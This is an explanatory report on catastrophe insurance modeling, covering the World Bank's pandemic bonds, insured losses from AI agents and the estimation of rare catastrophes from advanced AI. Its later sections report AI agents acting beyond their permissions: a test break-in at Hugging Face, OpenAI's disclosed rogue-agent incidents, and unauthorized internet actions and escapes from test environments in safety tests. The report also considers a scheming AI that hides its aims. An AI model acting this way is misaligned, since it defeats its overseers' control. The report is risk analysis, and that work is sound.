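| Class B bonds | $95 million | 100% | $95 million |
| Class B swaps | $55 million | 100% | $55 million |
| Total | $425 million | 46% | $195.8 million |

Class A bondholders still made money, because over nearly three years they had collected about 19% of their principal in interest above the benchmark rate and they lost 16.67%. Class B bondholders had collected about 32% and lost all their principal.

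On April 27 the facility's committee divided the money among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. The shares depended on population and reported cases, with extra weight for countries weakened by conflict. WHO, UNICEF, the Red Cross federation and other agencies spent the money on protective equipment, medical supplies and similar needs. The last of it reached the countries by September 30, nine months after the outbreak began.

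The World Bank said IDA countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, or 0.62% of the world total. Many of these countries could test few people, so the low count may not mean the money came early for them. Their reported cases had also grown more than sevenfold, to 35,195, by April 24, before the committee allocated anything, according to the World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020). Grants averaged about $3 million per country. The World Bank Group separately committed up to $160 billion to the pandemic, roughly 800 times the payout.

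### Were the premiums worth paying?

Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the facility received $195.84 million, or $1.83 for every dollar of premium. By AIR's estimates, the expected payout over three years was about $64 million, so donors had paid about $1.67 for each dollar of expected payout. The bonds matured on July 15, 2020, and would have paid nothing if the same pandemic had begun after that date.

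Insurance buyers normally pay more than the expected payout, because investors need a reward for risking their money. The extra cost makes sense when the buyer could not easily afford the loss. That case is hard to make for the World Bank, which raised far larger sums for COVID-19 through its ordinary lending. A stronger argument is political, because Clarke and Meusz write that donors prefer to respond to visible suffering and rarely pay in advance for a crisis that may never come. They credit Kim with persuading donors and IDA to commit $114.5 million to the insurance window.

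### The critics and the World Bank's reply

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist who had coordinated its work on pandemic influenza, published the best-known criticism of the facility in Nature in August 2019, calling it "a good deal for investors, not for global health." She counted $75.5 million in premiums paid to bondholders and $31 million that had reached people fighting outbreaks, according to *The devil's in the detail*, a 2025 review of new ways to finance pandemic response.

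COVID-19 soon overturned that comparison of payments, but Jonas's objection to the bonds' purpose does not depend on it. Jonas (2019) argues in *Pandemic bonds* that the money should have gone to disease surveillance, laboratories and veterinary services, and cites World Bank estimates that such spending returns 25% to 88% a year. Those returns probably depend on how many pandemics the spending would prevent, which is no easier to check than AIR's probabilities. But a better laboratory in Congo would have been useful in 2018 whether or not the outbreak caused deaths in Uganda.

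That October, Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics and Bangin Brim published a similar analysis in the BMJ. They concluded that the facility had not delivered the swift funding promised, according to LSE's *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests* (2019). Lawrence Summers, a former World Bank chief economist, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake."

Mukesh Chawla, the World Bank's adviser on pandemic finance, replied that the facility filled the gap between the first response to an outbreak and large-scale humanitarian aid, according to Financial Advisor's *Investors cash in on Ebola bonds that haven't paid out*. That is a reasonable purpose, and it fits the contract better than Kim's promise of cash with the first case. But costs can rise quickly during that gap. In 2014 WHO put the cost of an effective Ebola response at $5 million in the first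 month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

The World Bank claimed that the facility could have released about $100 million by July 2014, according to Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time*. Under the final terms, the facility would have released $45 million after the first 250 Ebola deaths.

Clarke and Meusz trace much of the dispute to the facility's two official goals, which were to provide money quickly and to help create a market for pandemic insurance. The World Bank could have achieved the second goal even if it overpaid investors. Without that goal, they argue, the Bank would have had to explain why insurance was better than a larger cash fund.

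### Errors in the model and choices in the contract

The main complaints about the bonds concerned their terms, not AIR's probabilities. The negotiators chose the 12-week wait, the cross-border condition, the limit on Class A losses and the rule that only affected countries could be paid, so even a perfect model of Ebola would not have changed the payout in Congo.

AIR's probabilities are almost impossible to judge from one payout. At AIR's estimate of 9.44% a year, Class B had a 26% chance of paying at least once in three years. If the true yearly chance had been twice as high, the three-year chance would have been 47%, which is less than twice as likely.

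Two contract terms together delayed the COVID-19 payout by about seven weeks. Without the growth condition, the payout would have come due on March 24 instead of in mid-April. Without either that condition or the 12-week wait, it would have come due around the end of February.

Meenan, a colleague of Clarke and Meusz, thinks the designers may have included the growth condition to lower the premium, since it made a payout less likely. He doubts that investors asked for it, because it made their risk harder to understand. Madhav and colleagues suggest that the designers wanted evidence that an epidemic was still getting worse when the money arrived. The negotiations were private, so neither explanation is certain.

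Basis risk is the chance that a parametric payment does not match the need. A contract can pay when there is little loss or, as in Congo, fail to pay when there is a great deal. A modeler can help measure this risk before anyone signs by running every simulated outbreak through the contract's conditions to find how often the contract would pay and how many severe epidemics it would miss. The World Bank and its donors could then have decided whether a lower premium was worth missing a large epidemic in a single country.

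The growth condition raised a modeling problem because AIR could simulate infections, but the contract depended on the cases that governments reported to WHO. Reported cases vary with the supply of tests and the quality of surveillance, and poor countries often have few tests and weak surveillance. Meenan warns that the bonds might not have paid for COVID-19 if reported cases had followed a slightly different path in spring 2020.

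### What replaced the facility

In April 2019 the World Bank began looking for a modeling firm to help design a second facility, which it planned to market around May 2020 (World Bank 2019). It shelved the plan in the summer of 2020. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued that a pandemic was the wrong moment to give up on arranging money in advance, but the World Bank let the first facility's insurance lapse in July 2020 and closed that facility on April 30, 2021.

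Its main successor, the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, gives grants and has no parametric trigger. Unlike the old facility, it pays for prevention and preparedness as well as response. Under its 2025 rules, emergency money goes through agencies and projects already in place, according to the Pandemic Fund (2025). According to the World Bank's *Ebola outbreak response Democratic Republic of Congo Uganda* (2026), the fund began arranging grants for surveillance and laboratories when Ebola struck the two countries in 2026, and the World Bank considered adding cheap loans and grants from its Crisis Response Window.

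Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, set up a $500 million fund in 2024 to obtain vaccines within days of an emergency. A committee decides when to pay, drawing on WHO's assessments. Such a committee could have responded to the 2018 outbreak in Congo without waiting for deaths in Uganda. But Madhav and colleagues point out that countries cannot easily predict which outbreaks will qualify.

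Grants also depend on donors paying what they pledge. By mid-2025 the Pandemic Fund had pledges for only half of its $2 billion goal, and two thirds of the pledged money was due from the United States. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) called the fund's future uncertain if the American money did not arrive, and reported that the fund was considering issuing a bond to private investors.

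## Estimating insured losses from AI systems without claims data

AIR had at least four influenza pandemics to learn from when it modeled the World Bank's bonds. An insurer pricing losses from AI systems in late 2026 has many lawsuits and incident reports to study, but few settled claims and no single AI failure that has produced claims at thousands of companies. Most insurers are covering such losses anyway, under policies with no terms about AI.

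### What insurers cover in late 2026

Insurers describe AI losses in fairly familiar terms. Chubb calls AI a multiplier of existing perils such as cyberattacks, crime and liability, rather than a source of entirely new kinds of claim. A cyber policy may pay if an AI system leaks customer records, and an employment practices policy may cover an employer whose hiring tool discriminates. Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* adds that new technologies bring exposures that are harder to measure.

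It is often unclear which policy covers an AI loss, or whether any does. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They point out that a lawyer's invented citation may look like professional negligence, while a poisoned data source could count as a hack or as a technology company's error. They coded insurers' public statements, not contracts, so their results better reflect what insurers advertise than what they would pay.

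Much of this exposure is through silent cover, as property insurers' exposure to NotPetya was. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as moving money or changing software, with little or no human oversight.

Many insurers are preparing to remove this cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The filers include Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant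 could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was involved. Verisk's standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect in January 2026, and in July the company confirmed that it was drafting one for AI agents.

These filings don't show how many policies now exclude AI. AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. CSIS also cites a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, in which 90 of 112 combinations of AI loss and policy type are excluded. But some of those losses would be excluded with or without AI. Employment policies, for example, don't cover data breaches of any kind, so the count overstates how much cover insurers have withdrawn because of AI. Cyber insurers have mostly not excluded AI. QBE, MSIG and Beazley were instead clarifying how their existing wording applies to it, according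 to a Reuters report cited in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026).

A few insurers and specialist agencies sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. The Geneva Association describes standalone policies as nascent and says AI extensions to ordinary policies typically come with sublimits or conditions.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
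| Munich Re | An AI model performing below an agreed level | Insurer and client agree on the measure in advance |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false output, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per client |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI risks of companies such as the voice-software firm ElevenLabs | Up to $50 million per client |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium and large companies using it |
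| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies developing or deploying their own models |
| CFC | Explicit AI cover within seven existing products | Began in June 2026 |

Coverage limits for AI risks are small compared with the largest claims. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

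### Why one model creates accumulation

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other companies build into their products. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Thousands of an insurer's clients in banking, shipping and health care may therefore rely on the same model, and a defect in it could cause losses at all of them. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses."

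Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why signing more clients does not help. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a failure in the shared model, *S* the average loss per client in a year when it fails, and *I* the average in other years. As the number of clients grows, the standard deviation of the average loss approaches

√(*q*(1 − *q*)) × (*S* − *I*)

Suppose an insurer's clients all use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. They lose an average of $1,000 each in an ordinary year and $100,000 each in a year when the model fails. The expected loss is $1,990 per client, and the standard deviation of the average loss per client never falls below about $9,900, however many clients the insurer has. If the clients' losses were independent, that standard deviation would shrink toward zero as the number of clients grew.

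Spreading clients across several providers may not prevent them from suffering losses together. Zurich and the University of St. Gallen examined this approach in a report published on November 23, 2026, based on 50 expert interviews. They distinguish concentration, in which many companies depend on one provider, from correlation, in which different systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that two companies using different products could make similar errors while both systems were running normally. Changing suppliers may not remove concentration either, because two products with different names may run on the same model or cloud service.

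Four providers might each have a 2% yearly chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance of all four having one in the same year is about 1 in 6 million. If half of each provider's risk comes from a weakness they all share, that chance rises to about 1%. Spreading clients evenly across the providers would still help, because a fault at only one provider would affect about a quarter of clients.

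The Zurich study doesn't show which of these cases is closer to reality. Of the 50 people interviewed, 36 were Zurich executives. Business Quarter notes that the study did not measure how often systemic failures occur or what they cost. Its main example, the CrowdStrike outage, did not involve AI and illustrates only the risk of many companies depending on one supplier. The study sorts AI risks by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. Insurers can in principle cover limited, well-understood losses with existing products, but the largest systemic losses may need government help.

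### CyberCube's six families

A modeler building an event set must first decide what kinds of event to include. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum set out a classification developed at the cyber modeling firm CyberCube. It covers four ways AI affects insurance: the information used to build a model, the intelligence it supplies, the tactics it gives attackers, and the technology it runs on. They derive six families of event from these four.

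| Family | What goes wrong | One of CyberCube's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a company builds or uses a model breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books |
| Output generation failure | AI gives bad information to a person, who acts on it | Deloitte's partial refund to Australia for a report with invented sources |
| Automated decision failure | AI makes a harmful decision itself | An OpenAI agent's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face during a test |
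| Physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or trick it | The engineering firm Arup's loss of about $25.6 million to a deepfake video call |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model or a service it relies on fails, or a provider withdraws it | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 for several weeks in mid-2026 |

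Keeping these families apart matters for estimating costs. CSIS argues that AI insurance has no stable average loss because one kind of failure, false content, has produced losses from 812 Canadian dollars (an airline chatbot's invented refund) to $1.5 billion. But the $1.5 billion was for using pirated books, and Arup's loss, also on the list, was a fraud, so one curve fitted to all of these losses would mix different kinds of risk.

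The framework provides categories but no rates or loss amounts. CyberCube leaves insurers to determine which of their policies cover each family, because policy wording differs between companies. Most of the framework's examples concern a loss at one company. Laux and colleagues rank supply chain failure among the most systemic of the six.

### A supply chain failure worked as a disaster scenario

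Suppose a provider releases a faulty update to a popular model. Over several hours, agents running on the model corrupt some of their users' business records. The provider then takes the model offline for three days. An imaginary insurer has 20,000 business clients.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 20,000 | Data: the insurer's records |
| Clients using AI agents | 50%, or 10,000 | Guess, which a questionnaire could improve |
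| Agent users relying on this provider | 30%, or 3,000 | Partly data: three providers have over 80% of deployments |
| Affected clients whose business is interrupted | 20%, or 600 | Guess |
| Affected clients with corrupted records | 5%, or 150 | Guess |
| Affected clients sued by their customers | 2%, or 60 | Guess |
| Length of the outage | 3 days | Guess, informed by shorter cloud outages |

Each interrupted client earns $200,000 a day, a figure the insurer could take from its records. If a quarter of the client's business stops for three days and the policy has a 12-hour waiting period, the insurer covers 2.5 days of lost income. The insured loss is then $200,000 × 0.25 × 2.5, or $125,000 per client. The other costs per client are guesses.

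| Loss | Policy most likely to pay | Clients | Cost per client | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Cyber | 600 | $125,000 | $75 million |
| Restoring records | Cyber | 150 | $1 million | $150 million |
| Lawsuits | Professional or technology liability | 60 | $2.5 million | $150 million |
| Total | | | | $375 million |

If the percentages of affected clients with each kind of loss were all half or double these guesses, the total would range from $188 million to $750 million. If the number of affected clients were also half or double, the range would be $94 million to $1.5 billion. The number of clients with damaged records is especially hard to estimate. Laux and colleagues say that an external scan can show that a company uses Claude, but cannot easily show what the company uses it for. An agent that edits the accounts looks much the same from outside as one that drafts emails,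 so a scan may not reveal which companies' records are at risk.

The contract wording could change the loss estimate even more. Some cyber policies might cover lost income only after an attack, and there was no attack here. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers for now, which could eliminate most of the $375 million, but they acknowledge that insurers can't enforce this exclusion without logs showing what caused the loss. An insurer that paid a claim would have little chance of recovering its money from the provider. Standard contracts commonly cap a provider's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a client with a $1 million loss and a $20,000 yearly bill might recover only $20,000.

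To set a price, the insurer would also need to know how often the event occurs. The expected cost per client is about $940 a year if it occurs once in 20 years on average, and $94 if it occurs once in 200. The withdrawal of Fable 5 does little to narrow this range. The model had been available for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it.

### What can stand in for claims

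Cloud outages are the closest substitute for the scenario's three days offline. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) cites several papers that price insurance against cloud failures by modeling downtime. Records of past outages can help estimate how often a service stops and for how long. They contain no information about failures in which a model stays online but gives wrong answers. Such failures also have no fixed moment of discovery from which to count the hours.

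Cyber claims can help estimate the cost of restoring data or notifying customers, since those costs may be similar whether a hacker or an AI agent caused the damage. They are a weaker guide to how often agents cause such damage. Xu and colleagues used 10,037 incidents from a public database of security breaches to check the kinds of loss in their model, not to estimate how often agents fail.

Their main substitute for claims is the agent's activity log, which records each file it reads, command it runs or message it sends. Fixed rules score every action on five features, including whether anyone can undo it and how much it could affect. The method then combines these scores with the client's assets and the policy terms. Leaving out any share of the loss the client keeps, the expected claim is

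chance of failure × share attributable to the agent × insured part of the loss

If a task has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, 80% of it attributable to the agent, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible, the expected insured loss is 0.01 × 0.8 × $90,000, or $720. For an agent that can only read files, the figure would be zero. An insurer could therefore charge two users of the same model very different premiums.

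Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. Its average pricing error was $569, compared with $17,700 when every user of a product was charged the same price. But they measured the error against losses calculated from their own rules, because no history of settled claims involving AI agents exists. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 calculated losses they reviewed, so the rules look reasonable, but this doesn't show that an insurer would pay those amounts.

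The score did less well on real logs. Given a failed coding task and a successful one, it ranked the failure as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On 1,000 real coding logs, using the scores to decide when to review or restrict an agent reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, with losses again calculated by rule. The method also works only for agents with a defined job and limited permissions. Logs from ordinary days cannot show how often a shared model will have a fault that makes many agents go wrong at once.

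### Why incident counts are not frequencies

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These cases help modelers decide what to include in an event set, but they don't provide a failure rate without the number of tasks the agents ran. Nineteen failures would be about one in 53,000 if the agents ran a million tasks, or one in 53 million if they ran a billion. There may also be failures that OpenAI didn't find or publish, and the cluster in May and June could reflect when the company was looking for them.

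CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 safety-test runs, a rate of 8% with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. An insurer can't apply that rate to an agent that books hotel rooms, because the runs were safety tests. CSIS also reports that none of the summer's escapes from test environments caused substantial real-world harm, so insurers have almost no data for estimating the cost of a claim.

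Trends in incident databases are just as ambiguous. Stanford's AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from the year before. Over the same period, companies' spending on advanced AI grew by more than 300%, according to Trout and colleagues, so incidents per dollar spent fell by at least 60%. Neither figure measures risk per task, because journalists may miss most failures and spending is a crude measure of use. Trout and colleagues construct their own ratio of incidents to usage and discuss biases in both parts.

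### Shared data or small limits first

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling policies with low limits and raising the limits as claims data comes in. Trout and colleagues argue that this "will not work" for AI agents, because the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. Over the three years a lawsuit might take to settle, that length would double about nine times, so the claim would involve a much less capable system than the one the insurer was then covering.

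Trout and colleagues propose that insurers and reinsurers build a shared database of public incidents and their clients' own. Governments would require companies to disclose severe incidents, and a voluntary, anonymous system at the federal standards agency NIST would collect other reports. Modeling firms would write formal catastrophe scenarios for failures at shared providers and for harmful interactions between AI agents, and insurers would track how many of their clients relied on each model. With this and other coordination, they think companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030.

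CSIS also recommends an incident database at NIST, modeled on aviation's reporting system. It considers this the cheapest of its four main recommendations and the one the others depend on. CSIS says the database would supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are. That is too optimistic if the reports are voluntary, for the same reason that OpenAI's 19 cases give no rate. Anonymous reports can reveal near misses that companies would otherwise hide, but insurers' pooled records would be better for pricing because insurers know how many policies they sold as well as what they paid.

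The case for starting small is stronger than Trout and colleagues acknowledge. Insurers found claims data good enough for pricing everyday cyber losses, which also change quickly. A narrow job, such as answering questions about refunds, may also change more slowly than the most capable agents do. Several of the blueprint's contributors, including its lead author, work for AIUC. The company would benefit from industry standards for AI insurance, and its own policies are limited to $50 million.

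Cyber insurance also shows the risk of relying on policy sales alone to produce loss data. The market took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS notes that insurers never systematically pooled their incident data. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied that market's lessons for AI, recommend that regulators require standardized incident data instead of waiting for insurers to produce it.

Small limits also do not prevent accumulation. If the 3,000 affected clients in the scenario each had only $1 million of cover, the insurer could still owe up to $3 billion. It would need a cap on its total loss from one model failure, or reinsurance above a certain amount. To set either, it would have to know which clients use which model. An insurer selling small policies today could start by asking for that information and for access to agents' logs after a loss. Otherwise it may know what it paid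 on its first few hundred claims but not whether they had a common cause.

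## Estimating rare catastrophes caused by advanced AI

An insurer can sell small AI policies and learn from the claims, but this won't work for the largest losses researchers worry about, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, a pandemic started with an AI-designed virus, or an AI system that people can no longer control. A single event of this kind could cost more than all the premiums collected before it. None has happened, so anyone estimating the risk has to work out how such an event could happen and how likely each step is.

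### When insurers model causes

Causal modeling breaks an event with no record into steps that have one. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the main emergency pump fails to start after 1% of breaks, and the backup pump fails 10% of the time. Multiplying these three rates gives one meltdown in a million years of operation. But this assumes that the pumps fail independently. If whatever stops the main pump always stops the backup too, the rate is one meltdown in 100,000 years.

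Insurers seldom pay to model new kinds of catastrophe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, writes that they invest in causal models when claims data are sparse and one loss could be severe enough to justify the cost. Industry insiders told him that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. But when a risk is both new and catastrophic, insurers tend to leave the market rather than model it. By his account, they tried to model nuclear accidents and large terrorist attacks in advance only after governments had pressed them to offer cover.

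The nuclear case is the most encouraging for insurers. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study multiplied failure rates in the way described above and estimated the risk of serious core damage at one in 20,000 reactor years. A 1981 analysis of premiums implied that insurers expected about one in 400. According to Trout, a 1992 review of accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This may be partly because insurers were cautious, since premiums usually include a margin for uncertainty. The 1981 analysis also came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The case is a warning about causal modeling, because the best-known early example put the risk at a fiftieth of the insurers' figure.

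Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, also compares how insurers priced cyber, pandemic and terrorism losses. He concludes that they do fairly well with risks they have recognized, even with little data, and very badly with risks they haven't thought of. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 without much trouble, while insurers of businesses that closed took heavy losses. Whether a risk counts as recognized depends partly on hindsight. AIR had released a pandemic model in 2013, and the insurers of hotels and restaurants knew that pandemics happen but hadn't thought through what governments would do in one.

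### How *Dark Speculation* works

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for finding unrecognized risks. One team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe that has not happened. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. An agency adds these figures to the estimates for catastrophes that have happened, publishes the story and the new total, and commissions another story.

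The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scatters radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The instructions specify the street corner, the amounts of explosive and cesium, and the wind direction, so an insurer can look up which of its policies lie in the path of the contamination. But the Treasury asks mainly for losses, not probabilities, so the exercise is a precedent only for estimating losses, which is the easier half of the proposal.

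In one of the paper's AI stories, a terrorist designs a nerve agent with an AI system's help and spreads it on New York subway trains carrying 5,000 passengers. Carpenter and colleagues want stories to include a step at which someone could have prevented the disaster, so that the exercise would produce ideas for safeguards as well as prices. In this case, a government could monitor requests to the AI system and check laboratories for the necessary materials.

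The risk is calculated as an average annual loss. For a kind of catastrophe that has happened, the estimated rate λ is the number of events divided by the years of observation, and ξ is the average loss per event. For an imagined catastrophe, the underwriters supply both numbers. Carpenter and colleagues call the sum of λξ over every kind of catastrophe, observed or imagined, the process-knowable risk estimate.

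They compare this with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history but happens to notice a fraction π of the imagined risk. For each imagined catastrophe, that analyst's expected loss is too low by

(1 − π) × λξ

and the variance of the yearly loss is too low by (1 − π) × λ(σ² + ξ²), where σ² is the variance of the loss from one event. The example below uses invented numbers.

| Kind of catastrophe | Yearly rate | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
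|---|---|---|---|
| Observed three times in ten years | 0.3 | $0.2 billion | $0.06 billion |
| Imagined, scenario A | 0.02 | $5 billion | $0.10 billion |
| Imagined, scenario B | 0.005 | $40 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Total | | | $0.36 billion |

An analyst who used only history and noticed neither scenario would estimate losses of $0.06 billion a year, a sixth of the total. If each kind of event causes a fixed loss, the analyst would also estimate a standard deviation of $0.11 billion instead of $2.9 billion.

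However, Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against their own estimate, not against the true risk, so leaving out the scenarios' positive expected losses necessarily produces a shortfall. The comparison shows that speculation improves accuracy only if the underwriters are roughly right, and the model assumes that their errors in estimating losses average out to zero. If they set the rates of both scenarios four times too high, the true expected loss is $0.135 billion. The combined estimate is then $0.225 billion too high, while the estimate from history alone is only $0.075 billion too low. In dollar terms, estimating an imagined risk at more than double its true value produces a larger error than leaving it out.

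Carpenter and colleagues keep writers and underwriters apart mainly to guard against exaggeration. A skeptical underwriter can give a lurid story a very low rate, but the rate would have to fall steeply as the imagined loss grows. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, a story about a $10 trillion disaster adds $10 billion a year, nearly 28 times the total in the table.

The sum is also valid only if the scenarios don't overlap. If ten writers describe slightly different subway attacks and the underwriters rate each at 0.1% a year, the total comes to 1%, even if all ten are versions of one event. Hurricane modelers avoid this double counting by dividing a known total rate among their simulated storms, but nobody knows the total rate of AI catastrophes.

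In the model, catastrophes arrive at random, so one this year doesn't change the chance of another. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks are more likely to cluster, for example after criminals discover a new technique. They suggest that random arrivals may still suit a scheming AI system, one that hides its aims, because it would avoid being predictable. But such a system might also wait until it was more capable, and the rate would then rise over time. It might also choose a plan that nobody had written a story about. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, which conflicts with publishing them after every round.

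The routine also leaves out losses that build up gradually, and it can't measure how many catastrophes remain unimagined. After many rounds, a team could become overconfident that few are left. In theory the team should stop when another story would cost more than it is worth, but the story's worth depends on catastrophes nobody has thought of yet. The paper's argument is mathematical and includes no trial with real writers and underwriters.

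### Putting numbers on AI-assisted harm

Researchers have gone further with cyberattacks, where the steps are well known. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) sets out a method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies it to several kinds of attack. The researchers choose an attacker, a target and a technique, divide the attack into stages, and use historical data to estimate the yearly damage without AI. Experts then estimate how much AI help would change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.

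The experts tie these estimates to AI systems' scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill, so that the modelers can revise the risk when a new system scores higher. Working alone, each expert first gives a best guess and a confidence interval. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, and the modelers combine the revised ones. Barrett and colleagues also used language models as simulated experts. A simulation draws from all the estimates thousands of times to produce a range for the yearly damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review based partly on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that AI raised the risk across the types of attack, but for different reasons. For example, some attacks became more frequent, while others became possible for less skilled criminals.

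The width of the range depends heavily on whether the errors in the experts' estimates are independent, which the experts may never discuss. Suppose an attack costs $100 million a year without AI, and experts are 90% confident that AI multiplies each of the four factors by between 1.2 and 2. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, they partly cancel, and the yearly damage is between about $350 million and $960 million. If the experts are too high or too low on all four together, the range is $210 million to $1.6 billion. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Estimating the correlations instead is a lot of work, because a model with ten factors has 45 pairs.

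They also warn that a benchmark score shows whether an AI system has a capability, not how often criminals will use it. The damage that would occur without AI will also become harder to estimate, because once most attackers use AI, nobody will be able to observe what they would have done without it.

Estimates for wider categories of harm rely much more on opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi survey of 272 experts, who assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They estimated that, if current trends continue, 18 of these each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, they put the chance above 10% for five kinds of risk, including weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% for all 24.

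An insurer could do little with these figures. If each of the 18 risks has a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 85% when they are independent but 10% when they always occur together. Lost wages of $100 billion spread across many countries would count as catastrophic even if insurers received no claims. As with the cyber models, a reader who doubts a figure can't tell which step to dispute, because the survey gives figures for whole categories. RMS had the same difficulty in 2005, when it asked hurricane experts for rates and their answers were similar but hard to check.

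### The hurricane template, module by module

| Module | In a hurricane model | Possible AI counterpart | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event set | Simulated storms, with rates based on more than a century of landfalls | Faulty updates, AI-assisted attacks, engineered outbreaks, loss of control | No stable record from which to estimate rates |
| Intensity | Wind speed at each building | Length of an outage, systems breached, infections in each city | No single measure for all events |
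| Exposure | Buildings, with their locations and values | Companies that depend on an AI model, and people whom its misuse could harm | Few records of who depends on what |
| Vulnerability function | Damage at each wind speed | Loss at each length of outage or level of infection | Some data on outages and disease, none on loss of control |
| Contract | Deductibles, limits and exclusions | The same terms, plus liability law | Untested wording, and losses nobody can pay |

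The event set is the part of hurricane modeling that carries over least well to AI, because there is no agreed list of features to recombine in the way that hurricane modelers recombine pressure and forward speed. Jackson and colleagues describe one substitute, in which assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools and ask what harm each could enable. Assessors are less likely to miss scenarios this way than by relying on a writer's imagination, but the method produces broad bands of risk instead of yearly rates.

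Existing methods for modeling intensity and vulnerability apply better to people misusing AI than to AI systems escaping control. A virus designed with AI help would spread from person to person like any other, so an existing pandemic model could estimate the deaths, given the virus's characteristics. AI would change how often such outbreaks begin and perhaps how deadly they are. Modelers could likewise use existing estimates of what a blackout costs for an attack on a power grid. For an AI system that escapes control, there is no agreed measure of intensity against which to plot damage. Researchers have also done little work on failures that emerge when many AI agents interact. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people in the world study them full-time.

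Insurers could collect much better exposure data than they have. Trout and colleagues list several things that nobody tracks systematically, including what share of AI agents rely on the same cloud services and data sources, and which agents exchange information with one another. Insurers could use this data as they use property addresses in hurricane models. But it would help only with failures that spread through customers, and the victims of an engineered outbreak may have no connection to AI.

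The contract calculation needs the least change. If an insurer caps its total payment at $500 million and the cap holds in court, it knows the most it can lose, however often the event occurs.

### Changing rates and systems that react

Even a good estimate of an AI event's rate could soon be out of date. Jackson and colleagues warn that rapid improvements in AI can suddenly shift the probability of harm. The pace of improvement may also change, a subject the research organization METR addresses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

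If the rate of some catastrophe is 0.1% this year and doubles every year, the chance that it happens within five years is about 3%, compared with 0.5% if the rate stays the same. But a modeler can't simply raise every risk estimate as AI improves, because defenders use the same systems as attackers. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Better AI could raise or lower the rate of successful attacks, depending on who uses it first.

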